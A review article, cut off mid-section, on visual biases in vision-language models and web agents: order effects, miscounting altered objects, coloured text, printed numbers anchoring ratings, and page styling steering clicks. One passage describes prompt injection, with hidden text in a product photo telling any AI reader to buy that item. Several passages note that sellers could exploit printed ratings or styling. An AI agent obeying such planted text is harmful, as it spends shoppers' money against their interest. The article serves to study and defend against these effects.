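# Systematic visual biases in vision-language models and their exploitation in automated decisions

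## How vision-language models turn images into decisions

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents, compare products and operate websites. When a model compares products or operates a website, it uses images to make decisions, and visual bias can affect those decisions. Visual bias is a repeatable shift in a model's output caused by a visual feature that is irrelevant to the task.

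A web agent is a model that reads web pages, often as screenshots, and acts on them by scrolling, clicking or buying. If a shopper asks one to buy a wooden chair and two sellers offer the same chair at the same price, the agent might choose the chair photographed in a sunlit room beside a plant over the one photographed against plain white. If the sellers swapped backgrounds, it would then buy from the other seller. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) ran comparisons of this kind on nine models and found that edits to background, lighting and staging shift choices substantially. The shopper in this example loses nothing because the chairs are identical, but sellers choose their own photographs, and the same bias could lead an agent to buy a worse or more expensive chair.

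Developers have already delegated some image-based decisions to models, and the best-documented cases are in AI development. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team assembled 30 million images to teach a model to read text, with other models supplying the labels and no human annotators. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, studies model judges, which score or compare outputs in place of a human rater. In this study, they pick which of several generated images a user would receive. Delegation is less well documented in shopping, hiring and property. Cherep and colleagues name all three as tasks for agents, but they cite only research systems and proposals, so it is unclear how much real money or how many real job applications such agents handle.

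### From pixels to a click

The chair photograph starts as a grid of pixels, which the model cuts into small square patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models from scratch to compare designs. They cut images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, giving 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. They later doubled the image's height and width because reading text and charts needs finer detail, which raised the number of patches to 1,024.

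A vision encoder then turns the patches into lists of numbers, called visual tokens, that the language part of the model can use. Each token represents one small area of the image but also carries information from the surroundings, because the encoder combines information across patches. Designs differ in how much detail they keep. The Qwen3-VL models merge each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into a single visual token, and most of the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cap each image at between 70 and 1,120 visual tokens. The language part cannot recover detail that the visual tokens lose, so anything it outputs about that detail is a guess.

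The language part receives one long sequence: the visual tokens of both photographs plus the words of the request. It processes the sequence through attention, the weights by which a model draws on some parts of its input more than others when producing an output. At each attention step, token $i$ gets a match score $s_{ij}$ with every token $j$ that it may draw on, and the model converts the scores into weights:

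$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights add up to one, so within a single step, more weight on the plant means less on something else, perhaps the joints of the chair.

In the models of Brown and colleagues, the visual tokens of one image can all attend to each other, while text tokens can attend only to what came earlier. If a model extends this scheme to two photographs, the second photograph's tokens can attend to the first's, but not the reverse. This asymmetry between the two options is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the order effects described below.

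Attention weights may not explain a model's choice, and the model may not have used the relevant part of the picture. *Where To Look?* (2026) uses causal tracing, which intervenes on a model's internal values to find which of them drive an answer. It reports only weak alignment between the patches that drive the answer and the region that the question concerns. The work covers one family of encoders so far.

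At the end the model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text. If the only possible answers are "A" and "B", with scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of "A" is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

When two identical chairs have the same price, most of the differences that should separate their scores cancel out, and the background decides which chair scores higher. If the score for "A" is higher by 0.1, "A" has a probability of about 52.5%. Many systems always output the most likely answer, so they would buy chair A every time. Clicks work the same way. The agent writes a button's label or a pair of screen coordinates, and ordinary software carries out the action.

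### What CLIP training rewards

Most vision encoders are trained in a separate, earlier stage. The most common method is the one used for CLIP, a family of encoders trained to place matching images and captions close together in one numerical space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, using 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions.

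With $N$ pairs in a batch there are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ (here, the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers) and $\lambda$ for a scale that the model learns. Training lowers the quantity

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_{ji}}}\right]$$

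The first term rewards finding the right caption for an image, and the second rewards finding the right image for a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to tell each image apart from 32,767 others.

CLIP training pushes a model to encode whatever helps match a picture with its caption. A caption such as "oak chair in a sunny living room" makes the room and the light worth encoding. The number of slats in the chair's back helps little, because people seldom mention it in captions. The training objective doesn't separate the object for sale from its setting. This is an inference from the objective and does not prove that CLIP training causes any particular bias, but it makes a strong response to setting and mood unsurprising.

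Later encoders changed the training calculation more than the underlying idea. The review *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP-style encoders as the most common choice and notes that many developers moved to SigLIP, a variant that scores each image-caption pair on its own instead of making comparisons across the whole batch. Two competing companies build on the SigLIP family. Qwen3-VL starts from published SigLIP 2 weights and trains them further. Google's Gemma 3 also has a SigLIP-style encoder, according to the model descriptions in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

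One obvious reason to reuse an existing image encoder is cost. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text samples, and few teams would want to repeat that when the weights are free to download. Another reason is that some existing encoders are already aligned with language. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares one of these with an encoder trained on images alone, and finds that the image-only encoder learns slowly once attached to a language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired 70 encoders with three small language models. They measured whether images that an encoder places close together have captions that the language model also places close together. Encoders that scored well on this measure tended to produce better combined models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and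 0.90. The encoder therefore partly determines which images the language model can treat as similar.

A sensitivity in a shared encoder may appear in products from several companies. How often this happens has to be measured. Companies share encoders partly out of habit. Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one when both used the same total amount of computation. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was trained this way. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate encoder and feeds image patches to the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

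### Three standards for calling a choice biased

The chair example fails a standard of consistency, which is that a change irrelevant to the task should not alter the choice. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) applies this standard to the image's position among the words of the prompt, and defines bias as a change in the decision relative to the average over all possible positions. Consistency is easy to test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it does require deciding what is irrelevant, which can be difficult. A plant behind a chair is irrelevant to someone buying the chair, but plants in a hotel lobby are part of what a guest pays for. Cherep and colleagues concede that some of their edits add minor amenities that could rationally make an option more attractive.

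A second standard is whether the answer is true. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged chair against every background passes the consistency test, but its answer is wrong.

The third standard is the user's interest, meaning whether the user would want the choice. Testing this needs evidence from outside the model. Seo took 300 requests for images of culturally specific scenes, each with three or four candidate images that people had already rated from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the request. The judge never received the ratings. Seo calculated regret, the rating of the best available image minus the rating of the image the judge chose. For a judge with 4 billion parameters, the average regret was 0.160. On the 121 requests where it chose the same image in all three image orders tested, average regret was lower, at 0.074, but still above zero.

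Even in ordinary cases, an agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. An agent that prefers the sunlit chair may describe both photographs accurately, so it fails on consistency but passes on truth, and if the chairs are identical, the user is no worse off. People seem to share this preference, which is a partial defence of the agent. Participants in the study by Cherep and colleagues chose the original images in about 30% of comparisons and the final edited versions in 62% to 68%. That defence might be enough for a shopper who wants a pretty picture. But if the shopper delegated the purchase to compare price and durability, an agent swayed by staging is still doing the job badly.

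The standards describe failures without specifying their cause. A model can misperceive an object, or perceive it correctly but favour it because of how it is presented. An attacker can also cause either failure deliberately by computing a perturbation, a change to pixel values so small that people rarely notice it.

### Forced choice, chance level and order reversal

Most experiments on visual preference use forced choice, a test in which the model must pick one of the options shown. The result is a selection rate, the share of trials in which the model chooses a given option. It means little without the chance level, the rate expected from random picking, which is 50% with two options. Seo had 100 requests with three candidate images and 200 with four, so random picking would select the first image in (100 × 1/3 + 200 × 1/4) / 300 of cases, or 27.8%. The 4-billion-parameter judge picked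 the first image in 48.8% of its calls.

Suppose a model always picks the first image. An experimenter shows it the sunlit chair first and the plain chair second, a hundred times, and records a selection rate of 100% for the sunlit chair, which looks like a strong preference. The experimenter then swaps the images, which is called order reversal, and the model picks the plain chair a hundred times. Pooled over both orders, each photograph has a selection rate of 50%, the same as chance, so the model could appear unbiased. Only comparing its answers for the same pair in both orders reveals that it always picks the first image.

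Real models respond to both the order of the images and their content, so the reported preference rate depends on how the experimenter accounts for order. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs of photographs, each shown in both orders, a model picks the sunlit version both times in 50 pairs, the plain version both times in 10, and whichever comes first in 40.

| How the experimenter counts | Selection rate of the sunlit version |
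|---|---|
| Sunlit version always shown first | 90% |
| Both orders pooled | 70% |
| Only pairs with the same answer in both orders | 83% |

All three figures correctly describe one model. Cherep and colleagues mark pairs with contradictory answers as inconsistent, then discard them or analyse them separately. This removes position effects from the estimate but limits it to pairs on which the model had a stable preference, so readers need to know how many pairs were excluded.

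In Seo's data, reordering the candidates changed the 4-billion-parameter judge's choice on 60% of requests. For one request, a Chilean family lunch, the judge chose the first image in every order, so the human rating of its choice was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on which image came first. The judge still responded to content, since it picked images from the best-rated image generator about twice as often as chance would predict. A related model with 8 billion parameters showed almost no position bias, so a result for one model may not hold even for a closely related one.

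Checking a model's choice against a second model's is a poor substitute for swapping the order of the images. Seo paired the 4-billion-parameter judge with a weaker one that was also biased toward early positions. On the 59 requests where they agreed, the chosen images were worse than random picks.

### Hidden instructions are a different problem

A seller can also steer an agent with written instructions. The page or the photograph might contain an instruction, in tiny or faint type, for any AI reading it to ignore the other listings and buy this chair. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works because the model follows the instruction. A sunlit room in the photograph works differently because it contains no instruction.

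An experiment can distinguish the effect of a hidden instruction from a visual bias by replacing the instruction with text of the same size, colour and position that gives no command, such as a note about delivery times. If the effect disappears, the agent was following the instruction, but if it remains, the cause is visual, perhaps the presence of text in that spot. Some cases fall between the two, such as a "best seller" badge, which makes a claim without giving a command. One of the editing procedures that Cherep and colleagues tested added promotional text to product photographs.

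The difference matters most for defence, because a filter that removes commands doesn't change the sunlit room, and software that gives every chair the same background may leave a written command legible.

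## Misreadings of altered objects, coloured text and embedded numbers

Even without a hidden instruction, an agent can choose badly if it misreads a photograph. The clearest examples involve familiar things with one detail changed. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed five leading 2025 models pictures of five-legged mammals and three-legged birds and asked how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly about 2% of the time, and in 94% of their answers they gave the usual number, four for a mammal and two for a bird. A blind spot is a kind of visual fact, such as the number of legs in these pictures, that a model regularly misses or misreports.

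### Familiar objects with one part changed

Vo and colleagues first checked that the models knew the ordinary versions. On 66 unaltered images, all five models named the subject and gave the right count every time. They then built 1,392 test images in seven groups. For the animals, an image generator drew well-known species from the side and then added a leg to each. People discarded the pictures where the extra leg was unclear, which left 91 animals. Image generators also altered logos on cars and shoes, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe. Computer code drew the flags, chessboards and other abstract images. Each question came in two neutral wordings that did not name the subject, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

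| What the models had to judge | Correct answers | Answers matching the usual fact or pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |
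| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% |

Including the optical illusions raises the models' average score from 11.4% to 17%. The illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gives 50%, and many of the images were ordinary illusions with textbook answers. The models scored 78% on the ordinary illusions and 24% on the altered ones.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the altered images, such as whether a five-legged puma has four legs, and the models averaged 25% accuracy. All five models misidentified the four-striped logos on a pair of shoes as Adidas logos. An agent that screens listings for counterfeits would need to notice such differences, although the study did not test shopping. Asking the same model again would rarely help, because over five runs o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeated their most common answer 93% of the time, and their stated confidence averaged 91%.

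In a test with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, accuracy fell to 50%, and people often gave the animal's usual number of legs. A quick glance seems to push people toward the same mistake as the models, but a little more time usually prevents it.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a broader test with newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. The two pictures in a pair differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. They kept most counts small, because models also lose accuracy on large numbers of ordinary objects. Sixteen models, choosing from four possible answers, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they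 chose the usual count 77% of the time, whereas simple miscounting should have spread the errors more evenly over the wrong options.

Models had more difficulty with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added one. Missing parts are probably also more important in shopping, since someone buying a used chair has more reason to worry about a missing leg than an extra one.

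### Newer models

Models have improved unevenly on these images. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 31%. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%, but it still counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 5% of the time. In results published with ByteDance's *Seed2.0* models, Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. General ability is a poor guide to performance on these images, since GPT-5.2 beat Seed2.0 Pro on several of the science and mathematics tests in the same results.

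CounterCount includes more recent models and shows the same disconnect between scores on ordinary and altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the sixteen models on ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B with 62.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning in these runs, so the models may score higher at their normal settings.

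The strongest models of late 2026 count ordinary objects well. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. Neither model appears in CounterCount or in ByteDance's comparison. Sonnet 5's results suggest that their accuracy on ordinary objects may not carry over to altered ones.

### Longer reasoning, hints and examples

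Vo and colleagues sorted the answers of three reasoning models (Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini) by the length of the reasoning before them. Accuracy rose with length to about 40% and then declined. The share of answers giving the usual count kept falling even as accuracy declined, so the models' mistakes were more varied after very long reasoning.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, because the models set the length themselves and may have reasoned longest about the images that were hardest for them. Alzahrani and colleagues have cleaner evidence because they tested the same four models on the same pictures with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 percentage points on average, a small gain compared with the gap of about 48 points between models and people.

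Letting a model crop and zoom also helped only a little. With these tools, o4-mini's accuracy on the benchmark of Vo and colleagues rose from 23.2% to 25.1%, but it used them on only 30% of questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 52%. The model may have used the tools where they were most useful, so forcing it to use them on every question might not raise overall accuracy to 52%.

Warnings also had modest effects. Telling the model that some images were digitally altered and that it should count only what it saw raised accuracy in CounterCount by 4.3 points. Examples can help more, at least for some models. When Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered animal with correct labels, its accuracy on animals rose from 10% to 25%. Stronger labels and a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs raised it to 61%.

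With the same hint, o4-mini's rate of usual answers dropped from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. It mostly stopped answering "four" but still rarely found the right number. This model, at least, had a separate difficulty with counting that its bias toward the usual answer had hidden.

A reference photograph can help a model notice alterations, but it is not a dependable way for an agent to spot a difference between a product and its advertised version. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that adding the original image beside the altered one improved seven of eight models, with a gain of 7.8 points for GPT-5. But when Vo and colleagues showed five models two animals side by side and asked whether the animals had the same number of legs, the models correctly said no only 12% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

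### Evidence from inside the models

When a model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, the vision encoder might have lost the fifth leg, or the visual tokens might encode it while later processing favours the usual answer. The second possibility involves a language prior, an expectation the model has learned largely from text, such as that dogs have four legs.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95% of the time. The complete model was right only 50% of the time, which is chance, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language part still scored 89%, so information that distinguished the two kinds of picture was present almost to the end, but the model's answers did not reflect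 it.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the five-legged animals came from an extra round of editing, so the classifier could have picked up traces of the editing instead of the leg. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) guards against this kind of problem by redrawing the ordinary images with the same generator, and a similar control would make the classifier test more convincing. Second, language priors can't be the only cause of this model's counting errors. When Vo and colleagues ran the comparison with plain rectangles, the complete model scored only 66% and the classifier scored 99%, even though nobody has a strong expectation about whether a picture contains four rectangles or five.

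In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) went further by changing a model's internal values. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of ordinary and altered images from the benchmark of Vo and colleagues, and it answered correctly on 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the altered ones. They also trained a small classifier to read the count from the model's state at each layer. In about half the cases where the model's final answer was the usual count, the classifier could confidently read the true count at some intermediate layer. In a version of the model with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, the figure was 62.5%.

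The next step was a swap. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on an ordinary image, but at one layer they replaced the state at the end of the prompt with the state from the altered image. They then measured how far this moved the margin

$$t = z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{usual}}$$

where $z_{\text{true}}$ is the model's score for the count in the altered image and $z_{\text{usual}}$ its score for the familiar count. Swaps in the early and middle layers barely moved the margin. At layer 27, about three-quarters of the way through the model, the effect jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, and at the output it reached 0.301.

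The last figure is the full effect of altering the image, since a swap at the output substitutes the altered image's result. A rise of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. If the model already strongly favours "four", an extra leg that raises the odds of "five" by about a third will seldom change the answer.

The location of the jump is harder to interpret because, after a swap in a middle layer, later layers can still use the ordinary image's visual tokens, which may weaken the swap's effect. The experiment therefore shows when the image starts to affect the answer, and only in the 3-billion-parameter model. It doesn't identify a place where the model discards the correct count.

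Some other evidence for suppressed knowledge is weaker. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that taking eight answers instead of one from a model raised the chance that at least one was correct by 15 to 22 points, and treats this as a sign that the model already had the visual evidence. But eight guesses are more likely than one to include the right number, even if the model extracted nothing useful from the image.

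The findings on attention are mixed. Vo and colleagues found cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B put heavy attention on all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four". Alzahrani and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the relevant parts when they gave the usual count, and that amplifying this attention reduced the error. These findings can both be true if attending to the right place helps but is not enough.

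Ordinary benchmarks can miss all of these misreadings. Zhou and colleagues blurred test images in steps until no outlines remained. On RePOPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture, about half of the answers never changed, and over 90% of those were correct. A model can answer these questions correctly by relying on what scenes usually contain.

### Shape, surface and position in the frame

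The language part can also change which visual evidence a model relies on. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. A model that answers "cat" rather than "elephant" is relying on shape over texture. Vision-language models often relied on shape more than their encoders did. Rewording the prompt moved the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%, while people choose shape about 96% of the time. An encoder's biases therefore don't fully determine those of the full model.

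Position in the frame is a simpler source of error. *V2R-Bench* (2025) tested 21 models on basic tasks such as recognising an object while varying its position, size, orientation and surroundings. Accuracy depended on where the object was in the picture. The paper attributes this to errors that build up between the encoder and the language part, and to a poor match between visual features and language. A language prior would not explain it, because a cup in the corner is as typical a cup as one in the centre.

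### Coloured and faded text

Many images that agents read are mostly text, such as screenshots and scanned documents, and the text's appearance can affect how a model interprets it. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) drew sentences in black on a white background, then recoloured only the positive or only the negative words, keeping the wording and layout the same. In "The new system is excellent but has terrible design", for example, "excellent" might turn green.

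They made 100 short sentences of this mixed kind. Each appeared once in black and in 36 coloured versions, which covered six colours at three strengths, applied to either the positive or the negative words. A model had to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers scored these labels as +1, 0 and −1. The bias of a colour condition $c$ is the change in the average score compared with black text:

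$$B_c = \bar{s}_c - \bar{s}_{\text{black}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_c$ is the model's average score over the 100 sentences in condition $c$, and $\bar{s}_{\text{black}}$ is its average over the same sentences in black.

Qwen2-VL-7B showed the largest shifts. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score rose by up to 0.42 when positive words were green or blue and fell by up to 0.48 when negative words were red. These are large changes. With 100 sentences, a rise of 0.42 could mean that 42 sentences moved up one label or that 21 went from negative to positive. However, these shifts were the most extreme among 36 conditions, so a typical colour had a smaller effect.

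In a second set of 100 longer sentences, all the positive words are in one half and all the negative words are in the other. The colour range in the table below is the gap between a model's most positive and most negative shifts.

| Model | Colour range, short sentences | Colour range, long sentences | Half that the model followed in long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |
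| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | First (93%) |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | First (97%) |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |

Qwen2-VL lost its colour bias in the long sentences, but only because it always followed the second half, which is a position bias. Ide and colleagues describe colour as secondary to position in this setting. That doesn't fit IDEFICS2, which became more sensitive to colour.

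The two LLaVA models were nearly immune in the short sentences. LLaVA-Mistral almost certainly read some of the words, because it matched the second half of every long sentence. Weak reading therefore may not explain the immunity, even though both models did very badly on questions about a longer passage drawn as an image.

To test whether the bias comes from the encoder, Ide and colleagues passed images of single words in different colours through CLIP and measured whether colour moved CLIP's representation of the word toward "good" or "bad". It did, with words closer to "good" when the colour was near green and closer to "bad" when it was near blue. But blue was among the colours that made Qwen2-VL more positive, so the CLIP result predicts the wrong direction for one of the main effects. The LLaVA models also use a CLIP encoder, yet they were the least affected. Colour associations in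 an encoder may contribute to the bias, but something later in the model must determine whether they affect the answer.

The researchers also tested the effect of contrast, using 100 questions with their source passages. They faded most of the text and left one misleading word in black. As the surrounding text went from nearly black to nearly white, the share of answers containing the misleading word rose from 24% to 36% for IDEFICS2, but only from 4% to 6% for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL was the model most affected by colour and least affected by contrast, so how these models rank on a single test of "robustness to formatting" could depend on which of the two it varies.

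The paper mentions recruitment as a motivation, but it tested four small open models on sentiment and question answering, with no CVs or hiring decisions. It also did not compare the models with people, who might reasonably take a bright green "excellent" as emphasis. The results justify testing coloured text in CVs but do not show how much an applicant could gain from it.

### Numbers printed on a photograph

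Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) tested whether a number printed on a photograph has this effect on models. Each of 700 street scenes from 14 cities appeared with the words "Rate this image as X/10" in a white box, with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six models then rated the visual appeal of every version from 0 to 10.

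Shalankin measured the effect with $\eta^2$, the share of all variation in the scores that differences between the groups account for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

The groups $g$ are the clean images and the six printed numbers, $n_g$ is the size of a group, $\bar{x}_g$ is its average score, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all scores $x_i$. A value of 0 means that the printed number made no difference to the average score, and 1 means that it determined the score entirely. Values ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning and the printed number was 2, 4, 6 or 8, it gave exactly that number as the score, whatever the photograph showed. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect in the models that Shalankin tested with and without it.

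The main wording is a command, so its results alone can't separate a visual bias from prompt injection. Shalankin also tried three other wordings on three of the models: "Score: X/10", "Another person rated this X/10" and a bare "X/10". "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, even though it contains no command. The bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. The bias therefore doesn't require a command, though in some models it seems to depend on a hint that the number is a rating. Sellers and others could exploit this wherever a model scores images, because a printed rating is easy to add.

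The paper's abstract overstates the effect of printed numbers relative to image quality when it calls it 2.5 times larger than that of severe degradation. The comparison tested one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with three levels of blur and three levels of file compression. Printed numbers moved its scores by 2.09 points on average, and degraded images moved them by 0.85. But the 0.85 figure averages all six levels, including mild ones, and moderate compression raised the scores. The strongest blur, which made the photographs nearly unrecognisable, lowered the scores by 2.15 points, so a printed number moved this model's scores about as much as the strongest blur did.

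Shalankin also trained classifiers to read the printed number from the internal state of five models, layer by layer. Accuracy reached about 95% somewhere between layers 4 and 12. A second set of probes predicted the score that the model gave to the clean photograph. In four of the five models, these worked best at a deeper layer than the one where accuracy in reading the number levelled off. In Gemma 3, both happened at layer 34. In most of the models, the number is therefore available before the model has finished forming its score, so it could influence the result. The probes only read the internal states, so they don't show that the number affects the score at those layers.

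### Training data, encoders and language priors

Language priors explain a good deal of the evidence on altered objects. The wrong answers cluster on the usual count, and writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 points in the tests by Vo and colleagues. But the priors may not come from language alone. Dogs in training images almost always have four legs too, and none of these experiments separates what a model learned from text from what it learned from pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model evidently recognises the subject from the picture without needing its name in the question.

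Recognising the whole scene seems to trigger the error. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. In CounterCount, blurring everything except the parts to be counted gave a smaller gain of 4.3 points, perhaps because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal.

Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of dots or marks per cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell. The models could not have memorised the answers, yet over half of their errors matched the number that would have fit the pattern in the odd cell. These errors are hard to explain by stored knowledge. The models seem to have a broader tendency to fill in a detail from its context, whether the context is general knowledge or the rest of the picture.

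If stored knowledge were the main problem, larger models should do worse, because they know more. Vo and colleagues found that larger models did worse in two open model families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the families they tested, so size by itself is probably not the cause.

The tasks a model is trained on appear to matter more. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that marks the location of each object it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right, while the five large commercial models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B reached 90% on the animals when it pointed to the legs before answering. Zhou and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 11.6% to 65.2% by training it on altered images. These gains are hard to explain if the encoder cannot detect the extra leg. They are also narrow, since Moondream-2B scored 0% on the patterned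 grids.

Printed numbers need a different explanation, because general knowledge would not lead a model to give a particular street in Cairo a 2. Models may learn from documents and charts that a printed value is usually the right answer to a question about it. A model that had learned this would read "Score: 2/10" correctly and then treat it as evidence about the street. Shalankin did not test this explanation, which would require comparing models trained on different amounts of such material.

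## How page layout, price and ratings shape what web agents choose

An agent can read a page correctly and still favour an item because of its position or appearance. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this by restyling one item on a page, keeping its words the same, and showing agents only screenshots. Other researchers have varied prices, ratings and labels, some using screenshots and some using text alone. Their results give a rough idea of how much appearance matters compared with the facts in a listing.

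### One restyled item on five real pages

Yu and colleagues saved copies of five web pages listing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news stories on NPR. On each page they took the first item as the target and edited the code that controls the page's appearance. They made 48 variants in eight families: background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, position on the page, card size, sharpness, and order in the list. A card is the box that holds an item's photo, title, price and other details. Human reviewers removed variants that broke the page.

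The four agents were OpenAI's computer-use agent and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent saw a window 1,200 pixels high and could scroll up or down 600 pixels at a time. Its instructions were to find the best laptop, hotel or other item and to click when it found a good option, so it could choose without seeing the bottom of the page. Each agent had 50 trials with each variant on each page.

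The main measure is the target click rate (TCR), the share of trials in which the agent's click landed inside the target's card. The effect of a variant is the difference from the unaltered page:

$$\Delta = \text{TCR}_{\text{variant}} - \text{TCR}_{\text{original}}$$

Yu and colleagues also recorded the target mention rate, the share of trials in which the agent's written reasoning referred to the target. They used another language model to check the reasoning for these references.

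| Agent | Unaltered page | Most-clicked variant | Item in a sidebar | Item last in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (24-pixel text) | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (card enlarged by half) | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 13.0% | 3.0% |

Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. Eight of the ten variants that OpenAI's agent clicked most were coloured backgrounds. Colour could also reduce clicks, as GLM clicked the target only 6% of the time on one shade of purple.

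Larger cards drew more clicks too. Compared with a card shrunk to 80% of its normal size, cards at 120% and 150% raised the click rate by 12% and 20%, apparently in percentage points. Enlarging a normal-sized card should produce a smaller gain. The evidence is less consistent for size than for colour. Six of the seven background colours passed the study's significance test, but the largest card did not (p = 0.08), and UI-TARS clicked the shrunken card more often than the normal one.

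The item lost most of its clicks when it was moved. In the paper's main ranking, the sidebar is the worst variant for OpenAI's agent, with a click rate of 5.5%, but the fuller ranking in the appendix includes several lower rates, such as 0.8% for an item at the end of the list. Distance from the top of the page can't fully explain the drop, because this agent's click rate also fell to 19% when the item moved into the page header.

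The mention rates suggest two different causes. When the target was last in the list, OpenAI's agent mentioned it in 15% of trials, compared with 65% on the unaltered page, so it probably often chose before scrolling that far. GLM mentioned an item in the header 92% of the time but clicked it only 14% of the time, so it evidently noticed the item but passed over it, perhaps because things outside the main list look like advertisements.

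Yu and colleagues compare these patterns with eye-tracking research, in which people look mostly at the first few items and ignore banners and sidebars. They tested no people themselves, so they can show that agents and people are biased in the same direction but not which are more biased.

### Blurred photos and blurred cards
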